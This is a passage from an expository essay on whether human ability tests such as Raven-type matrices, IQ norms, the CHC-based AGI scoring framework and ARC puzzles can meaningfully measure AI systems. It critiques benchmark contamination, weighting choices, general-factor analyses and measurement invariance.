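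*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failures on visual scenes, attributing 53 percent to perception and 5 percent to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest were failures to infer something the picture did not show directly.

These percentages depend on the questions. A benchmark of easy questions gives models few chances to fail at hard reasoning, and neither of the last two benchmarks includes matrices. Their results show that a wrong answer to a picture puzzle is weak evidence of poor reasoning, but they don't show how often a model that gets a matrix wrong has misread it.

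### What could a matrix score reflect?

A low score can come from poor reasoning or from misreading the figures, and a high score can come from reasoning, a shortcut or earlier exposure to the items. Each explanation needs its own check:

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The system misreads the figures | Ask what is in each cell, and give the same item as text |
| It uses a shortcut in the options | Hide the matrix, or remove the options and have it compose the answer |
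| It has seen the items before | Make new items with the same rules |
| It has a narrow routine, not a general grasp of the rules | Change the symbols, the length of the rows or the position of the gap |

*Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026) describes a study that used the first check, pairing each reasoning question with questions about what the picture showed. Suppose a system solves 40 percent of a set of picture matrices, describes every figure correctly in half of them, and solves 80 percent of the same items as text. If it solves only the items it can read, we would expect a score of .5 × .8, or 40 percent, so misreading would explain the whole gap between the picture and text scores. If it instead solved only 40 percent as text, the main problem would be reasoning.

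Prior exposure to the test items is harder to rule out. Much of the text that language models learn from comes from the internet, where the RAVEN and I-RAVEN items are available with their answers. Publishers try to keep Raven's own items secret, but don't always succeed. Developers rarely publish their full training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model has seen a particular item.

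New items avoid this problem. In *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote two programs for each of 36 tasks, one to generate puzzles and one to solve them. In one task, an object moves to the right by anywhere from 1 to 30 squares. A model that has inferred the rule should be as accurate when the distance is 23 squares as when it is 2, so the researchers measured how much accuracy varied across versions as well as average accuracy. Models from early 2025 did well on simple rules about size or number, and much worse on rules based on physical ideas such as gravity or reflection.

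But a new item can pose a familiar problem, as people's gains on alternate forms suggest. A model may have practised on far more matrices than any person has, and testing it on new items won't show how much of its score comes from that practice. A better check is to test the model on a rule it is unlikely to have seen in any matrix. Researchers can invent such a rule, but once they publish it, later models can learn it.

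Even a system that passes every check in the table may solve matrices differently from people. Shah and colleagues argue that researchers who want to use a model to explain human reasoning must say in advance which of its outputs should match which human measure. For instance, they could predict that the model will make more errors on the items that take people longest. A matrix test is better suited to measuring whether a system can solve new problems than whether it solves them as people do.

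### Why an IQ for an AI system is doubtful

Converting an AI system's matrix score to an IQ using a table of norms is simple, but the conversion depends on arbitrary choices.

Giving a language model an IQ score first requires choosing a comparison group. IQ norms depend on age, which a language model doesn't have. Comparing it with adults is a reasonable convention, but the result still depends on which adults took the test and when.

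The form of the test affects the result even more. In NeuroCognition, the nine people who chose among options averaged .43 on the text items, with a standard deviation of .167. GPT-5 scored .54, which is 0.66 standard deviations higher and would be an IQ of 110. When it composed its answers instead of choosing among options, the same calculation gives 113. On the picture items, if people's scores also had a standard deviation of about .17, GPT-5's IQ would be 53. Nine people are far too few for a norm group, but a better one would not eliminate the gap between the text and picture results.

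Scores also have a ceiling, as they do for able teenagers on the SPM. If two systems solve every item, the test cannot show which is better.

The most fundamental problem is that an IQ is useful mainly because it usually correlates with other abilities in people, and this correlation may not hold in AI systems. GPT-5 scored above the human average on one kind of matrix and far below it on another, which would be very strange in a person.

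Matrix tests designed for people can show that one AI system solves more items than another, or that a new version has improved. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls the use of human ability tests to benchmark AI "fundamentally misleading". These comparisons require only the number of items solved and a description of how the system received them, what tools it had and whether it had seen similar items before.

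## Can the human hierarchy of abilities be used to measure machines?

A matrix test covers only a small part of what people can do, so even a perfect score doesn't show how well an AI system remembers a conversation or understands speech. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose testing AI on the whole range of broad human abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which their co-author McGrew helped develop.

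### Ten abilities, ten points each

The framework has ten abilities, each worth 10 percent of a total score. Two OpenAI models earned the following points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
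| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each ability breaks down into narrower tasks, many of which have a pass mark. Science, for example, is worth two points, and a model earns both by getting top marks on American Advanced Placement exams in two of physics, chemistry and biology. The storage tasks test whether a model can recall something from an earlier session, such as an address the user mentioned that morning, and both models scored zero on them.

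The 57 percent is the score of one 2025 model, GPT-5. It failed most of the picture matrices it was given, but the best systems of late 2026 solved all of them in a small test, so some of GPT-5's other gaps may be smaller in newer systems too.

### How the reasoning score uses matrices

The framework calls fluid ability "on-the-spot reasoning". GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people know or believe. It got two of the four points for induction, or finding rules, and missed the single point for adapting to a rule that changes without warning.

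Hendrycks and colleagues test induction with two private sets of Raven-type matrices, each of which exists in words and in pictures. They work out the model's percentile among people on each set, average the two percentiles, and convert the result to points:

- Below the 50th percentile, the model gets nothing.
- From the 50th percentile up to the 90th, it gets one point.
- At the 90th percentile or above, it gets two.

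They do this once for the verbal versions and once for the pictures, for four points in all. Keeping the items private makes it less likely that a model has seen them, but it also means outsiders can't check them. The scale is also coarse, since a model at the 49th percentile gets the same zero as one that solves nothing. GPT-5's two points could mean it was in the top tenth on the verbal items and below average on the pictures, or moderately above average on both. The first seems more likely, given how badly it did on picture matrices elsewhere.

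The score for adaptation depends on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a hidden rule and have to notice when it changes. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models an adapted version that included the earlier moves in the prompt. The models reached the human range more often on this test than on the study's other two. A zero for adaptation may therefore depend on how the tester presents the cards.

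Hendrycks and colleagues note that reasoning tests such as matrices strongly predict people's performance on other cognitive tests, but may not predict an AI system's. They therefore give reasoning no more weight than any other ability, and they don't treat matrices as a strong indicator of a system's overall intelligence.

### What a total can hide

Adding up the points lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. GPT-5's perfect scores in mathematics and writing offset its zero for storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system with such a gap isn't general, however good its average. He proposes a family of averages that penalise uneven scores:

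average = (mean of scoreᵖ)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more than they do the geometric mean.

GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because its storage score is zero, and any product that includes a zero is zero. Fourati's table shows 16 percent because his calculation replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. That number is arbitrary, and making it a million times smaller would lower the result from 16 to 4 percent. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 3 points out of 10 and nothing else changed, the arithmetic mean would rise from 57 to 60 percent, but the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54 percent.

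Fourati prefers to average the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4. He argues that 24 percent is more realistic than 57 percent because GPT-5 scored only 10 to 18 percent on a hard reasoning benchmark. This argument is weak because a percentage of the points on one test isn't directly comparable to a percentage of the problems solved on another.

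The geometric mean also gives absurd results for people. A well-educated deaf adult would get zero for auditory processing, and therefore zero overall. Whether a gap is disabling depends on the work. An assistant that forgets everything overnight is a poor choice for managing a year-long project but may be good at checking a contract. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside it.

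Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that a slow system can still learn over time, whereas one that can't retain anything lacks something essential to intelligence. His illustrative weights, based partly on how strongly each ability loads on g in people, include 14 percent for reasoning and 6 percent for speed. But he gives storage only 7 percent, less than under equal weights. These weights raise GPT-5's score to 64 percent, even though it has the memory gap that worries him. Human loadings are a poor guide here because they reflect how people differ, and few people have no long-term memory.

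Reynolds also objects to testing each ability only once. He suggests retesting a system after a delay or without its usual aids, to see whether it keeps the same strengths and weaknesses.

### A general factor in AI benchmarks

A total score is easier to justify if abilities are positively correlated, as they are across people. Several researchers have looked for this pattern, called a positive manifold, in AI by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

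Krakauer reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a general factor that explained about 66 percent of the variance. They interpreted this factor as achievement, similar to crystallized ability, and found little evidence of fluid ability. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75 percent of the variance, with every benchmark loading above .76 on it. In Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90 percent.

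All three figures are above the 40 to 60 percent of variance that g usually accounts for in people. Krakauer's is high partly because he used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that captures the most variance. This method usually gives higher percentages than factor analysis because it doesn't set aside the variance specific to each test.

A strong general factor can appear even if models have no general ability. Suppose that newer models do better on everything because developers have more money, data and chips each year. Among models released at the same time, however, those that are unusually good at arithmetic are no better than the rest at science. If release date explains 60 percent of the variance on each of five benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks will correlate .60 across all the models. The first principal component then explains

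(1 + 4 × .60) ÷ 5 = 68 percent

of the variance, about as much as Ilić and Gignac's factor.

Krakauer checked how much of his own result came from this trend. Release date explained between 47 and 72 percent of the variance on his five benchmarks. When he removed the trend, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from .82 to .71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent. Progress over time therefore explains part of the factor, but most of it remains.

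Model size may explain much of the rest, since developers release large and small models at the same time and the large ones usually do better on everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for size. The factor disappeared in a statistical model where size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores. Training data could have a similar effect. A model trained on more textbooks and more code than others will probably do better on both science and programming benchmarks, even if neither skill helps the other.

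A factor that tracks model size could still reflect a real general ability, if size improves some capacity that every benchmark requires. But the scores would look much the same if size improved many separate skills at once. Spearman and Thomson had the same dispute about people, and correlations can't settle it in either case. Unlike psychologists, though, AI researchers could train two models of the same size on different data and see which skills change together.

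### Did the general factor fall apart?

Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI rose and then fell. He divided the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks in each: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs.

| Period | Models | Variance explained by first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
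| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

His explanation is that developers at first all trained ever larger models on more text, and then began to specialise. The last period includes the first reasoning models.

Four models are far too few to establish a decline. In Krakauer's own simulations, even with seven models, four unrelated benchmarks give a first component of 64 percent or more about one time in twenty. With four models this would happen much more often. When he pooled the models from all periods, the first component stayed above 90 percent throughout. He replies that the older models dominate the pooled data and mask the change. He also points to a drop from 92 to 77 percent on five benchmarks between the second and third periods, but each figure comes from only seven models.

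Ceilings on the benchmarks could also produce a decline. By late 2024 the best models were close to the maximum on some of the older tests, so their scores on those tests differed little. Correlations shrink when scores have a narrow range, as happens when university students take an easy matrix test.

Krakauer also removed the first component and examined the correlations that remained among the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten were negative, with an average of −.24, and he concluded that models trade some skills off against others. But removing the first component produces negative correlations by itself. When all the benchmarks have similar weights in that component, removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score from its five scores. Each model's remainders then add up to about zero, so a model above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on another.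 With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −.25.

The remainders for competition mathematics correlated with those for graduate-level science questions (.59), and the remainders for school arithmetic correlated with those for programming (.53). These correlations could point to group factors below the general one, as in the human hierarchy, though they come from just 19 models.

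### What a general score leaves out

Some researchers sum up a model's general capability in one number. Haznitrama and colleagues, for example, averaged each model's results on 11 standard benchmarks. But two models with the same average can perform very differently on a particular job, such as a company's own tasks.

A gap like this can exist alongside a strong general factor. If the factor explains 75 percent of the variance on a task, leaving 25 percent unexplained, the difference between two models with the same general score has a standard deviation of √(2 × .25), or about 0.7 of the standard deviation among all models. If scores on the company's tasks have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, two such models will differ by 14 points or more about one time in three. The factor is also strongest in samples that mix old and new models or large and small ones. Two leading models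 barely differ on it, so the choice between them depends on how well each does the particular job.

Matrices may also relate to the general score differently in AI than in people, for whom they are among the tests closest to g. Across the models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, picture matrix scores correlated only .09 with the benchmark average. But with ten models at most, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.6 to .7. Matrix scores correlated .87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract puzzles, but across only six models. Picture puzzles may therefore measure something that most AI benchmarks miss, which could be perception as easily as fluid ability.

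### Do the tests measure the same thing in people and machines?

Comparing the average ability of two groups of people requires measurement invariance, meaning that the test relates to the ability in the same way in both groups. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should interpret an AI system's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait until researchers have shown invariance between people and machines. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

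One example is the personality questionnaire statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was .60 in a sample of 470 people, but .25 when GPT-4 answered the questionnaire 100 times. The trait therefore explained 36 percent of the variance in people's answers to the statement, but only about 6 percent in GPT-4's.

The example shows that a loading can fail to transfer, but it is weak evidence about ability tests because it concerns personality and all 100 sets of answers came from one model. The answers differed only because the model picks its words partly at random, and there is little reason to expect that randomness to resemble differences between people.

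Comparing people with many different models would be better, but it is hard to define a representative sample of models. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of which derive from a few originals. Including them all would be like estimating correlations in humans from a few families with hundreds of near-identical twins.

Haznitrama and colleagues provide more relevant evidence by comparing how the difficulty of their three tests varied for people and models across conditions, such as text or pictures and easy or hard versions. Two people typically agreed fairly well on which conditions were hardest, with a correlation of about .79. GPT-5 (.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (.79) agreed with people about as well, but the correlation for the other eight models was near zero or negative. A very different order of difficulty is good evidence against invariance,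 although a similar order isn't enough to establish it, as the comparisons between social classes and countries showed. So for most of these models, a score is unlikely to mean what the same score means for a person.

CHC theory also comes from studying how people differ. An ability that everyone in a sample has to the same degree can't produce a factor, however important it is. Almost all healthy adults can remember that they had a conversation yesterday, so psychologists rarely need to test whether someone can, but this was the largest gap in GPT-5's profile. A machine can also have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for visual reasoning, such as recognising a shape after rotation.

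### The hierarchy as a checklist

The framework can avoid much of this criticism if it uses the human hierarchy only as a checklist. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system can do what a well-educated adult can do. Answering this doesn't require the abilities to correlate in machines, or a single capacity to cause the scores. For example, a model that can't recall yesterday's conversation lacks an ability that people have, whatever factor structure AI abilities turn out to have.

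CHC theory is a sensible source for such a list. Carroll compiled it from hundreds of studies, so it includes abilities that AI developers might overlook because their benchmarks favour knowledge, mathematics and code. The paper also adds items that matter more for machines than for people. Not making up facts earns four of the ten points for retrieval, and a natural-sounding voice earns three of the points for auditory processing.

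But a checklist doesn't justify the total score. Weighting the ten headings equally was a choice, and a different grouping would change the result. Reading, writing and mathematics, for example, make up 20 percent of the total. They could instead share one heading with general knowledge, as parts of crystallized ability. GPT-5's three best scores would then be averaged into one, and weighting the resulting eight headings equally would lower its total from 57 to about 47 percent.

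Benchmarks have the same problem on a smaller scale. Sühr and colleagues point out that one popular knowledge test has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. An improvement of ten percentage points in law therefore raises the overall score almost six times as much as the same improvement in chemistry, although nobody has shown that law is a better sign of intelligence.

A checklist also has to specify which aids are allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off tools such as web search for some tests. They argue that long prompts and search engines can hide a missing ability, as when a model rereads an entire conversation because it has stored nothing. Krakauer compares testing a model without its tools to forbidding a literate person to write. Both approaches are reasonable. Testing without tools shows what the model can do alone, which helps a developer decide what to improve, but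 an employer needs to know what the model can do with the tools it will have at work.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the French computer scientist François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He rejected counting skills as a measure of intelligence, arguing that developers can produce skill at almost any task with enough training data. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and both learn to solve 90 percent of puzzles of a new kind, one after seeing five examples and the other after 50,000. They would score equally on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent.

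This is closer to Cattell's idea of fluid ability than a list of achievements is. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so memorising one should help little with the next.

In 2025 the puzzles were still hard for AI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, reports that the best entry in the 2025 ARC competition solved 24 percent of a private set that people solve easily. Fourati reports that the strongest version of GPT-5 solved about 18 percent of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test. The systems of late 2026 have improved greatly on other abstract puzzles, so neither figure is a guide to their performance.

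A system can score higher on ARC without learning more efficiently. Developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them, which Chollet described as a way to "buy" skill. Calculating efficiency requires knowing how much relevant practice the model had, and companies rarely publish this. It is also unclear what should count as practice. A language model has read far more text than any person could, but a person has spent years looking at and handling objects, which may help with puzzles about shapes.

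Efficient learning is also only part of the human hierarchy. Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, which makes up a tenth of their total score. A system could work out a new rule from two examples and still forget it by the next session.
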